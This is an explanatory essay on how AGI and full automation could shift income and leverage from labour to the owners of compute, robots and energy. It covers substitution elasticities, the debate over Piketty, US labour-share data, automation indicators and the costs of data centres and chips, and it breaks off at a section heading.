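# Capital after AGI: how compute, robots and energy could replace labour as the main source of income and power

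## Labour, capital and money: what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people now do for pay. If such AI arrives and can also run robots, an economy could produce nearly everything with data centres, robots, factories and power plants, and little human work. Most people live on wages, their own or a relative's, and have much of their influence over employers and governments because others need their work. What happens to capital after AGI therefore matters for both income and power. Discussing either requires a few old terms, especially "capital", that economists use differently from most people with savings accounts.

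### A bakery with a baker, and one without

Economists call the things that go into production *factors of production*. Suppose a small bakery has a baker, an oven, a corner site and $20,000 in the bank. The baker supplies labour, which is mental or physical human effort that produces something of value. The oven is a capital good, meaning something people made that helps to produce something else. Chips, software, robots and power plants are also capital goods. The site is land. The $20,000 is money, which doesn't add to the bakery's output until the owner spends it on something like a second oven or a few months of somebody's work.

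Financial claims, such as loans and shares, determine who receives the earnings from capital goods. Suppose the owner borrowed to buy the oven and sold a third of the business to a cousin. The bank now holds a loan and the cousin holds shares, but there is still only one oven. Similarly, if a country's share prices double overnight, it has no more machines than before. We therefore group claims with cash, as money. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on AI and power that also argues money will buy more after AGI, uses "capital" to mean both capital goods and the money that can pay for them. That definition works well enough for one owner, who can usually exchange money for machines, but badly for everybody at once. If all savers sold their shares this month to buy chips, factories could not make many more chips this month, and the price of chips would jump.

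Land differs from capital such as ovens because nobody can make more of it. When ovens earn well, workshops build more, which pushes down what each one earns until it roughly covers the cost of building it. If the town gets richer, the rent on a corner site rises, and no new corner sites appear to bring it back down. Raw materials are a less clear case, since mines and farms can expand for a while, but they depend on deposits and soil that people did not build. Some models of AI leave this distinction out. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), an economist's account of work after AGI, focuses on compute (the computations that the available chips can perform per unit of time), counts energy as part of it where needed, and assumes that the combined total can grow without limit. This simplifies the algebra but obscures the question of who owns the sites and the fuel.

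The bakery takes in $100,000 a year after paying for flour and electricity. The baker gets $60,000 and the landlord $25,000. The oven cost $100,000 and lasts ten years, so each year it costs about $5,000 in interest, at a rate of 5%, and $10,000 in wear. That $15,000 is its *rental price*, the cost of using a capital good for a period, whether the bakery leases the oven or owns it. The *labour share*, the fraction of income paid for work, is 60%. The *capital share*, the fraction that goes to owners of capital, is 15%. The remaining 25% goes to the landowner.

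Then the owner replaces the baker. A $200,000 robot that lasts five years does the kneading and baking, at a rental price of $50,000 a year, made up of $10,000 in interest and $40,000 in wear. Software in a distant data centre takes the orders and plans the batches for $10,000 a year. The shop still bakes the same bread and takes in $100,000, but the $60,000 that went to the baker now goes to the owners of the robot and the data centre. The capital share is now 75%.

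*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls what the owner bought "artificial labour". It acts like labour in production, because it does tasks that would otherwise need a worker. In every other respect it acts like capital, because people can own it, accumulate it and make more of it. The robot's owner can buy ten robots, whereas a baker cannot sell her skill outright or own ten copies of herself.

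An automated bakery may still depend on labour elsewhere in the economy. If people build its robots, part of that $50,000 pays wages in a robot factory. Production needs no labour at all only when machines also build, power and repair the machines.

### Marginal product, wages and rental prices

The standard explanation for why the baker earns $60,000 is her *marginal product*, the extra output that one more unit of a factor brings while everything else stays the same. A bigger bakery across town has ten bakers, and an eleventh would add 120 loaves a day. At $2 a loaf after the cost of flour, that makes $240 a day, or $60,000 over 250 working days.

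If bakers cost $50,000, the big bakery gains $10,000 by hiring one more. So do its rivals, and they bid the wage up. If bakers cost $70,000, each bakery saves $10,000 by letting one baker go, and the wage comes down. It settles near $60,000. The baker at the corner shop earns about the same, because she could move across town.

The wage depends on what the *last* baker adds, not on what bakers produce on average or how much the town likes bread. More ovens usually raise the wage because each baker then has more to work with, while more bakers lower it. The same bidding ties the rental price of an oven to the income one more oven brings in, but workshops respond to a high rental price by building more ovens.

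All this assumes competition. The only bakery in a town can pay less than $60,000, and the only firm that makes the best robots can charge more than they cost to build. Restrepo assumes that compute and labour each earn their marginal product, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* assumes competitive pricing throughout. Assuming competition is a reasonable way to isolate the main forces, but it is a strong assumption to make about advanced AI, because it means that nobody has much power over prices.

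### A larger share at a lower rate of return

The *rate of return* is what a unit of capital earns in a year as a percentage of its value. People often take a falling rate of return as a sign that capital is losing ground to labour. It need not be, because the capital share also depends on how much capital there is:

capital share = rate of return × value of capital ÷ total income

Imagine an economy without land that has $300 of capital and $100 of yearly income (the figures could be in billions). Capital earns 10%, so its owners get $30 and workers get $70. If capital grows while the number of workers stays fixed, the income that each extra machine adds depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. When wages rise 1% relative to the rental price of capital, firms raise the amount of capital per worker by σ percent. With σ = 2,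 a standard production formula gives income of 100 × (0.3√k + 0.7)², where k is the capital stock as a multiple of its starting size. The table shows the results if each factor earns its marginal product.

| Capital | Total income | Rate of return | Income of owners | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $100 | 10% | $30 | $70 | 30% |
| $1,200 | $169 | 6.5% | $78 | $91 | 46% |
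| $4,800 | $361 | 4.75% | $228 | $133 | 63% |

The capital share more than doubles even though the rate of return falls by more than half. Wages rise by 90%, but total income grows faster, so wages become a smaller share of it. Workers can therefore be better off even as income shifts towards capital.

When σ is 0.5, meaning machines are poor substitutes for people, the same growth in capital from $300 to $1,200 instead lowers the capital share from 30% to about 10%, and the rate of return falls to about 1%. Adding capital raises the capital share when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1.

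In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI as a form of capital, wages rise while labour's share of income falls across the whole range of elasticities around the paper's central estimate. Wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. But those estimates use data from an economy where machines still need people beside them, which may be a poor guide to one where they don't. In Restrepo's model, the price of a unit of compute settles at a constant while compute's share of income approaches 100%. Compute owners come to receive nearly all income by accumulating more compute, with no rise in what each unit earns.

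### Weapons and leverage

In the broad sense, capital is everything people have built to produce goods or to exert force, together with the money that can buy it. The definition includes weapons because shares, loans and leases are worth something only as long as somebody would enforce them. If an armed gang takes over a shop and no police come, the landlord can't use the lease to collect rent. A description of who owns the machines is therefore incomplete unless it also covers who controls the weapons.

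*Leverage* is the ability to influence others by withholding something they need or threatening a loss they cannot easily avoid. If the baker stays at home, there is no bread, so the owner has to listen to her, though less so if he can quickly find another baker. Leverage is different from income. One baker among hundreds may earn a decent wage but have hardly any leverage alone, while all the town's bakers have a great deal if they strike together. A retired baker on a pension has an income but no work to withhold. The Intelligence Curse argues that labour is most people's main lever of power.

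### AGI, full automation and the argument about them

People use "AGI" in several senses. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated person, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and any prediction about jobs. Restrepo's definition is the most demanding: some finite amount of compute must be enough to do each kind of valuable work, including physical work. In his view, enough compute could make up for even the lack of a therapist's human touch.

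Restrepo also distinguishes what AI *could* do from what people would choose to use it for, since compute is expensive and people may remain cheaper for some tasks. *Full automation* means that AI and robots can do all paid work, mental and physical, whether or not anyone uses them for all of it. AGI in the purely mental sense could exist for years without full automation if robots lag behind.

The worry about capital after AGI rests on a chain of four claims: machines replace labour; income moves to capital; ownership of the machines decides who receives that income; and people who are no longer needed as workers, taxpayers or soldiers lose their leverage. Any of these claims could fail. Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved to jobs the machines couldn't do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reply in *Remote Labor Index* that a calculator could not follow human calculators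 into their next job, whereas an AI with general mental skills might. Income may not move to capital if σ stays below 1. Ownership would matter much less if everybody had a stake. A baker who owned the robot that replaced her, for example, would lose her job but keep an income. However, she could no longer stop bread production by refusing to work, and she would depend on others to respect her ownership of the robot. People could therefore lose their leverage even in a country that had solved the problem of income, unless votes or something else replaced labour as a source of leverage.

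To measure how far AI can replace paid work, Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as 3D product models, floor plans and animated advertisements, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With a budget of up to $150 per attempt, one acceptable result could cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average human price of $633. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026, scored 41.3%, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

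That figure is a share of projects, not jobs. The index excludes work that involves talking with clients or working in a team, and each project comes with all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect high scores on such tests to push people toward planning, delegating and checking, without removing whole occupations. The index's most important omission is physical work, where AI is also improving. In Anthropic material quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, robots controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. The model scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. However, Anthropic ran that test itself, and a simulation is much more forgiving than physical work in a real workplace.

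## Why workers have received most income, and when machines would change that

Since the Industrial Revolution, rich countries have added machines much faster than people, yet most of their income still goes to workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, puts capital's historical share of income in the developed world at between 20% and 40%. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of capital's and labour's shares "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. It is surprising because one might expect adding so many machines to raise their owners' share. The usual explanation is that the machines needed people to work them.

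### Complements and substitutes

Two things are *complements* when having more of one makes the other more useful, like left shoes and right shoes. They are *substitutes* when one can replace the other, like butter and margarine. Ovens and bakers are mostly complements. If a bakery has two bakers and nine ovens, a tenth oven would go unused, but a third baker would be very useful. A robot that bakes by itself is a substitute for a baker.

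Most capital lies in between, and σ measures where. When σ is below 1, adding machines shrinks the owners' share of income, and economists call capital and labour *gross complements*. When σ is above 1, the two are *gross substitutes*.

Trammell and Patel illustrate gross complements with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Water is scarce, so they earn a lot. Any one of them can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it, and the gains go to everyone who drinks it.

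### Ten times as much capital per worker

The standard way to put numbers on this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is general productivity and α is the weight on capital. If each factor earns its marginal product, the function gives the rental price of a machine relative to the wage:

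rental price ÷ wage = (α/(1−α)) × (K/L)^(−1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by K/L turns prices into incomes:

capital income ÷ labour income = (α/(1−α)) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose owners start with 35% of income and workers with 65%. If we choose units so that capital per worker (K/L) starts at 1, then α is 0.35 and the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Now suppose capital per worker grows tenfold.

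With σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines cuts their rental price a hundredfold relative to the wage. The ratio of capital income to labour income therefore falls to a tenth of its earlier level, or 0.054, and the capital share falls to about 5%. With σ = 1, the relative rental price falls tenfold, which exactly cancels the increase in machines. With σ = 2, the price falls only about 3.2-fold, so the ratio rises to 1.7. Under perfect substitution, where σ is infinite, the price doesn't fall at all. The table shows the results for an economy that starts with $100 of income, rounded to the nearest dollar.

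| σ | Total income | Income of owners | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $35 | $65 | 35% |
| 0.5 | $146 | $7 | $139 | 5% |
| 1 | $224 | $78 | $146 | 35% |
| 2 | $309 | $194 | $114 | 63% |
| Infinite | $415 | $350 | $65 | 84% |

At σ = 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines but earn a fifth of their old income, like the oasis owners. Under perfect substitution, the economy is more than four times as large, but wages are unchanged.

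The formula holds α fixed, but automation may change it. When a machine takes over a job that only people could do before, α rises, which can raise the capital share even if σ is well below 1. A rising capital share therefore doesn't prove that σ is above 1, which complicates the argument about the past.

### Piketty's claim about the past

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep rising until wars or other shocks interrupt it. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their capital outgrows the economy. According to Raval, an economist who compared the book's model with the evidence, slower economic growth raises the capital share in the model only if σ is above 1.

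If a country adds capital worth 10% of its income every year and its income grows by 2% a year, its capital stock settles at five years' income. If growth slows to 1%, the stock settles at ten years' income. Capital has then doubled relative to income, so capital's share of income rises if the rate of return falls by less than half, which happens when σ exceeds 1.

Piketty thought σ was probably below 1 in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and rose above it later, because capital can take more forms in a diversified economy. His main evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and that the capital share dipped at the same time. If capital and labour had been gross complements, capital's scarcity should have raised its share. However, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*,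 he says he does not believe in the basic neoclassical model, but uses its language to answer people who think all would be well if the world worked that way.

The best-known objections come from the economist Matthew Rognlie. One concerns depreciation, the money owners need to replace worn-out machines. *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (Rognlie, 2014) points out that standard estimates of σ use *gross* returns, which include depreciation, whereas Piketty's argument concerns *net* income, which excludes it.

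As capital accumulates, depreciation can sharply reduce owners' net share of income even when their gross share stays the same. Suppose an economy has $200 of capital, which earns 15%, or $30 of a total income of $100. At a depreciation rate of 7%, replacing worn-out capital costs $14, so owners keep $16 of a net income of $86, or 19%. If the capital doubles and σ = 1, gross income rises to $123 and the gross capital share stays at 30%, or $37. Replacement then costs $28, so owners keep $9 of a net income of $95, or 9%. For the net share to rise, the gross σ has to be well above 1, and Rognlie argues that it would have to exceed most published estimates by a wide margin.

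The other objection is that the long-term rise in capital's net share in large developed countries consisted entirely of housing, as Rognlie (2016) found. Outside housing, the increase of recent decades only reversed an earlier fall. Houses don't replace workers, and much of the rise in the value of capital came from higher prices rather than more building. If house prices double, measured capital goes up even if nothing new is built. Piketty's method treats such a rise as accumulation, so if rents keep pace with prices, capital appears to accumulate without reducing its return.

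Most direct estimates also go against Piketty. Trammell and Patel cite firm-level work by Ezra Oberfield and Raval, which finds that the marginal product of capital falls quickly as capital becomes more plentiful. They also cite a review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The review suggests that the evidence for low substitutability is robust, at least for the United States. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries combined. The US estimate is fairly precise, but the other has a standard error of about 0.2, so it doesn't rule out a σ of 1. Autor and Kausik put the range in earlier studies at 0.5 to 1.5.

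Trammell and Patel add some less direct evidence. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, when they should have concentrated on improving capital if it were already a good substitute for labour. For example, if a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Finally, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. If capital could generate growth without more labour, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate.

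Taken together, this is good evidence that σ was below 1 for most of the period with data, but it is a weaker guide to what happens once the machines themselves change.

### Why full automation could reverse the verdict

Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Historically, capital lost value as it accumulated because there weren't enough workers to use it. If robots and computers can do the workers' part, a shortage of workers will no longer reduce the value of additional capital.

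In a hypothetical town, every loaf needs a minute in an oven and a minute of a driver's time. Once all the drivers are busy, another oven adds no delivered bread, so an economist studying the town would estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is zero. If self-driving vans then go on sale, each additional oven and van together increase the amount of bread delivered without needing a driver. The economist could not have learned this from data collected before the vans existed.

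The example also shows why the last few unautomated tasks matter. If the van still needed a person to carry the bread to the door, the town would have replaced one shortage of workers with another. Jones and Tonetti, who study how automation has contributed to growth, model such steps as "weak links" that limit total output. When they froze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth fell dramatically even though machines kept improving quickly at the tasks they already did. An economy that had automated most of its work could still pay a large share of income to the people who did the rest. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise if AI leaves some important goods and services dependent on labour.

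Their argument therefore depends on full automation, which they define a little more strictly than machines being able to do all paid work. It must be possible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital must be abundant. People might still work under those conditions, possibly for very high wages. Recorded or robotic music, for example, need not match a live violinist in every respect, but it must be close enough that audiences don't spend a growing share of their money on violinists as everything else becomes cheap.

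*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of such a future, similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share. Trammell adds that growth driven by capital might slow or stall if the economy keeps inventing goods that at first require human labour, although he thinks this is unlikely to hold growth back permanently.

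### How far the capital share would rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could make capital a better substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income, but disputes that the share would therefore approach 100%. He argues that this would happen only if labour became worthless, which requires perfect substitution, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour.

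Growth can continue without limit only if one more machine is always worth buying. Its yearly earnings have to cover depreciation plus the return that savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5%. In the economy with σ = 2 and an initial capital share of 35%, suppose capital initially earns 15% a year before depreciation. As machines accumulate, that return falls towards 5.25% without reaching it. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want another 3%, investors stop adding capital when the return reaches 8%. By then there is about 12.6 times as much capital per worker as at the start, and the capital share is 66%. If depreciation and the return savers want totalled only 5%, accumulation would never stop and the labour share would fall towards zero.

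A modest change in the cost of holding capital can therefore lead to a very different outcome. Albrecht thinks AI could raise that cost, which would count against Trammell and Patel's argument. Fast progress makes new machines better at replacing people, but it also makes existing machines obsolete. He considers it plausible that advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year. If investors also need 3% a year to compensate them for waiting, capital would have to earn 33% a year, no matter how much of it already existed.

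This constraint is serious, but the 33% probably overstates it. A chip becomes obsolete because a newer one does the same work for less money, so each dollar of new investment buys more computing. The total amount of computing could keep growing quickly even as each chip loses value.

In Albrecht's other route, perfect substitution, the table above shows workers receiving 16% of income after a tenfold increase in capital, but their wages are unchanged. If a robot can do a person's job, the person can still earn what the robot would cost. Labour becomes nearly worthless only if the robot becomes nearly free, and Restrepo's model of compute prices, for one, does not assume that.

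So the two sides disagree less about the next few decades than the titles of their essays suggest. Even Albrecht's middle scenario, a capital share of 50–70%, would be a drastic change for people who live on wages. Trammell and Patel's further conclusions about inequality depend on who owns the capital as well as how large its share becomes.

### The lowest US labour share since 1947

US data provide some evidence of whether the change has begun. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

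This number covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, but news reports often call it labour's share of GDP, as Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) did for the previous quarter. The series leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves. It counts benefits and employers' contributions as well as wages. It also includes the self-employed, but nobody can directly observe how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector.

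The numbers also change after publication, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) announced 52.9% for the second quarter, slightly below the later "record". It then revised its data going back to 2021, and the new indexes imply about 53.4% for that quarter.

The longer decline is harder to dismiss. The same indexes imply that the labour share fell from about 56.5% in 2017 to 54.5% in 2024. Workers' hourly compensation still rose by about 11% after inflation between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, but output per hour rose by 22%. Some of that gap arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produce, but even when adjusted for business prices instead, hourly compensation rose by only about 14%.

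Autor and Kausik think the fall in labour's share of income may have helped wages, because a technology that reduces workers' share of output can increase output by a larger proportion. They estimate that the decline accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, assuming competitive markets. If firms instead increased their share by gaining power over prices or pay, workers would have lost out.

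Other data put labour's share at different levels but also show it falling. Mint's *The big money in today's economy is going to capital, not labour* reports that labour's share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy, fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share of profits rose from 7% to 11.7%.

### Most of the fall came before recent AI

Autor and Kausik report that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. In FRED's annual series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), the capital share was 32.2% in 1987 and 32.3% in 2000, so labour's share barely changed over those years. If these figures are comparable, almost all of the 9.4-point drop happened between 2000 and 2019, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

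The quarterly series has fallen by about 1.5 points since 2023. Even if AI caused all of that, which nobody has demonstrated, its effect would be about a sixth the size of the earlier fall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), US central bank staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge the effects of AI on jobs and productivity to be small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

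AI may already be affecting some younger workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows payroll records from 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. But that age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline among the young, since the spread of remote work might explain part of it.

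### Explanations for the decline

Earlier technology is one possible cause of the decline. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that firms had replaced workers with computers and other equipment because these had become cheaper. This explanation works only if σ is above 1, because otherwise cheaper equipment would lower capital's share, and most of the estimates given earlier are below 1. Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu's explanation doesn't require σ to be above 1. In their account, machines take over particular tasks, which raises the weight α. They attribute about half the decline between 1987 and 2016 to this process, according to Mint. Manufacturing fits their account well, as factory workers' share of the value their industry added fell from 66% in 1980 to 45% by the 2000s.

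Market power, by contrast, can raise capital's measured share of income without making capital more productive. If the only bakery in town raises its prices, the owner's income goes up although the oven is no more productive. Statistics that divide income between labour and everything else count this monopoly profit as income to capital. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* interprets Rognlie's results as a sign of monopoly and rent-seeking. Goraya's *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications* explains similar facts as a possible result of firms responding efficiently to new technology. As production comes to rely on software and information, this response may make firms larger and change factor shares. Large profits alone don't show which explanation is correct.

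Housing matters a great deal for Piketty's long-run figures but much less for the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, which excludes owner-occupied homes. Rognlie's finding can therefore undermine Piketty's account of the past without explaining why the labour share in US business fell.

Accounting explains some of the decline too. Suppose a firm has $100 of income and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the software as an ordinary expense, the labour share is 60%. If they count it as an investment, the firm has produced $110 of output with the same $60 of pay, and the labour share is about 55%. US statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised the earlier data to match. As firms spent more on both, the measured labour share fell. Software also lasts only a few years,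 so more of the gross income that goes to capital is spent on replacements, and owners gain less than the fall in the labour share suggests.

Weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad probably reduced what workers could demand, particularly in the 1980s and 1990s. The annual series hardly moved before 2000, which doesn't fit that timing well, but weaker bargaining power could have affected pay with a delay, and the whole-economy measure has a different history. These causes can also reinforce each other, because a firm that can replace its workers with machines or move production overseas has less reason to give in to a union.

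The economist Paul Krugman argues that the AI boom can reduce labour's share of income even if AI can't do anybody's job, because spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing, factories and other sectors. A data centre uses a vast amount of capital and employs very few people, so moving money from a factory to a data centre reduces the demand for labour. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The argument depends on how much other investment would have happened without the AI boom, and the effect could reverse if the boom ended. Krugman also notes that labour's share was already falling before the boom, which this argument can't explain.

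No single cause explains every change in labour's share of income. Automation is the most likely explanation for much of the decline, but mostly through ordinary machines and software in factories and offices. The low labour share of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI has already become a general substitute for people.

### The Transformation Tracker

A better test would look for several changes that should occur together if capital were starting to drive growth on its own. The economist William Nordhaus proposed six such signs in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses three of them in its Transformation Tracker, which follows twelve US indicators. Five measure those signs, and the lab added the other seven. The tracker leaves out the most direct sign, a σ above 1, because timely and consistent estimates are too hard to maintain.

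Some of the twelve indicators, like faster output growth and a higher capital share, follow directly from the theory. Less obviously, real interest rates should rise, because machines yield higher returns and because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Energy use should also grow faster, even if each chip becomes more efficient.

For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and model how deviations from the trend persist from one period to the next. They use the model to generate many artificial histories, refit it to each, and simulate what might have happened after 2019 if the trend had stayed flat at its 2010 level. They then compare the actual average over the past year with these simulations. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between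 the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral. The readings of 1 July 2026 were as follows:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
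| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; capital share traced through the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any sector |

None was contradictory. In May the researchers had counted seven neutral readings, three mild and two strong. In both months they saw no decisive evidence of transformation overall.

Six of the twelve indicators reached "mild" or "strong", whereas about two or three would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But the test deliberately counts trends that merely continue from before 2019. The capital share is rated "strong" because it stayed on the path it was already following before ChatGPT. The label therefore describes how unusual the level is compared with 2010, not whether AI caused it.

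The supply-chain indicators come closer to measuring whether machines are replacing people throughout production. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a gadget. The manufacturer pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its own capital and spends $50 on parts. If the parts maker splits its $50 equally between workers and capital, $55 of the $100 goes to capital. Real supply chains have many more layers, and the tracker adds up capital's share across all of them. A figure of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, its parts and the machines that made them without any human labour.

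The share was flat or slightly falling in electronics, where one might expect to see this first. The highest share in any sector was also flat, and below a peak from earlier this century. Owners of capital are therefore receiving more of US income without any visible move towards production that doesn't need workers. Later productivity figures are consistent with this. Output per hour in nonfarm business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with an average rise of 2.2% a year since 1947.

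## Data centres and chips: what they cost, how long they last and what they earn

AI hardware is still too small a part of the US economy to explain much of the fall in labour's share, but spending on it is rising fast. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, chips and networks came to 1.4% of US GDP, twice the earlier figure of 0.7%, according to *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI. If AI replaces most human work, much of the capital that replaces it will be hardware of this kind. This hardware differs from the ovens and factories behind the usual estimates of σ, mainly because much of it loses its value within a few years.

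### What a gigawatt of data centre costs

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion, with about $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything around it. Other estimates differ, partly because they assume different chips and because some count the power for cooling in the gigawatt. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion in October 2025 (Techflie, 2025). Data centres using the newest chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, could cost $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

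Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* splits about $716 billion of spending into $430 billion for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for physical infrastructure. The table uses those proportions and breaks down the physical infrastructure using ranges from *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a compilation of industry figures.

| Part | Share of cost | Rough useful life |
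|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 60% | 5–6 years |
| Networking | 10% | 5–6 years |
| Power equipment | 12–14% | 15 years |
| Cooling | 6% | 15 years |
| Building shell and land | 5–6% | 15 years (land lasts indefinitely) |
| Fit-out and other | 6–8% | 15 years |

In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar of servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar of building costs 13 cents. At an interest rate of 10%, annual payments of that size would pay off the equipment in five to six years and the building in about fifteen, which implies useful lives of about the same length.

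Much of the data centre spending outside computing equipment goes on supplying electricity and removing heat. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites a breakdown by Bernstein in which generators and turbines account for about 6% of total spending, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%.

### The cost of one chip-hour

For a chip, as for an oven, the rental price depends mostly on interest and loss of value:

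yearly rental price = price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + electricity and operation

Unlike the bakery's oven, which lost value through wear, a chip loses most of its value by becoming obsolete. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an estimate that a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. At that pace, computing that costs a dollar today will cost 67 cents in a year, so a chip that has to compete with new ones should lose about 33% of its value. Over a longer period, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, which implies a loss of 24% a year. The 30% that Albrecht considered plausible lies between these two rates.

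A standard rack holds 72 B200s, a recent Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If the rack draws 120 kilowatts, a gigawatt of servers contains about 600,000 chips. At $44 billion per gigawatt, equipment costs about $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network, and the building costs about $23,000 per chip. The table also includes Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an assumed $1,500 for maintenance, staff and taxes.

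| Item | Calculation | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $50,000 × (10% + 33%) | $21,500 |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $23,000 × 13% | $3,000 |
| Electricity | 11,800 kWh × 8.34 cents | $1,000 |
| Maintenance, staff and taxes | assumed | $1,500 |
| Total | | $27,000 |

If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year, each rented hour costs the owner $3.86. Electricity accounts for only 14 cents of that.

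The hourly cost depends heavily on how fast the equipment loses value, which nobody knows in advance. If it loses a sixth of its original price each year, as under a common accounting rule, the cost falls to $2.69 an hour. If it loses half its value in the first year, the cost is $5.07. Epoch AI's own model, which spreads the cost evenly over the equipment's life, comes to $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt, or about $2 per rented hour for the same chip. If the equipment's life in that model is cut to three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion, or $3.10 an hour.

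### What chips rented for in 2026

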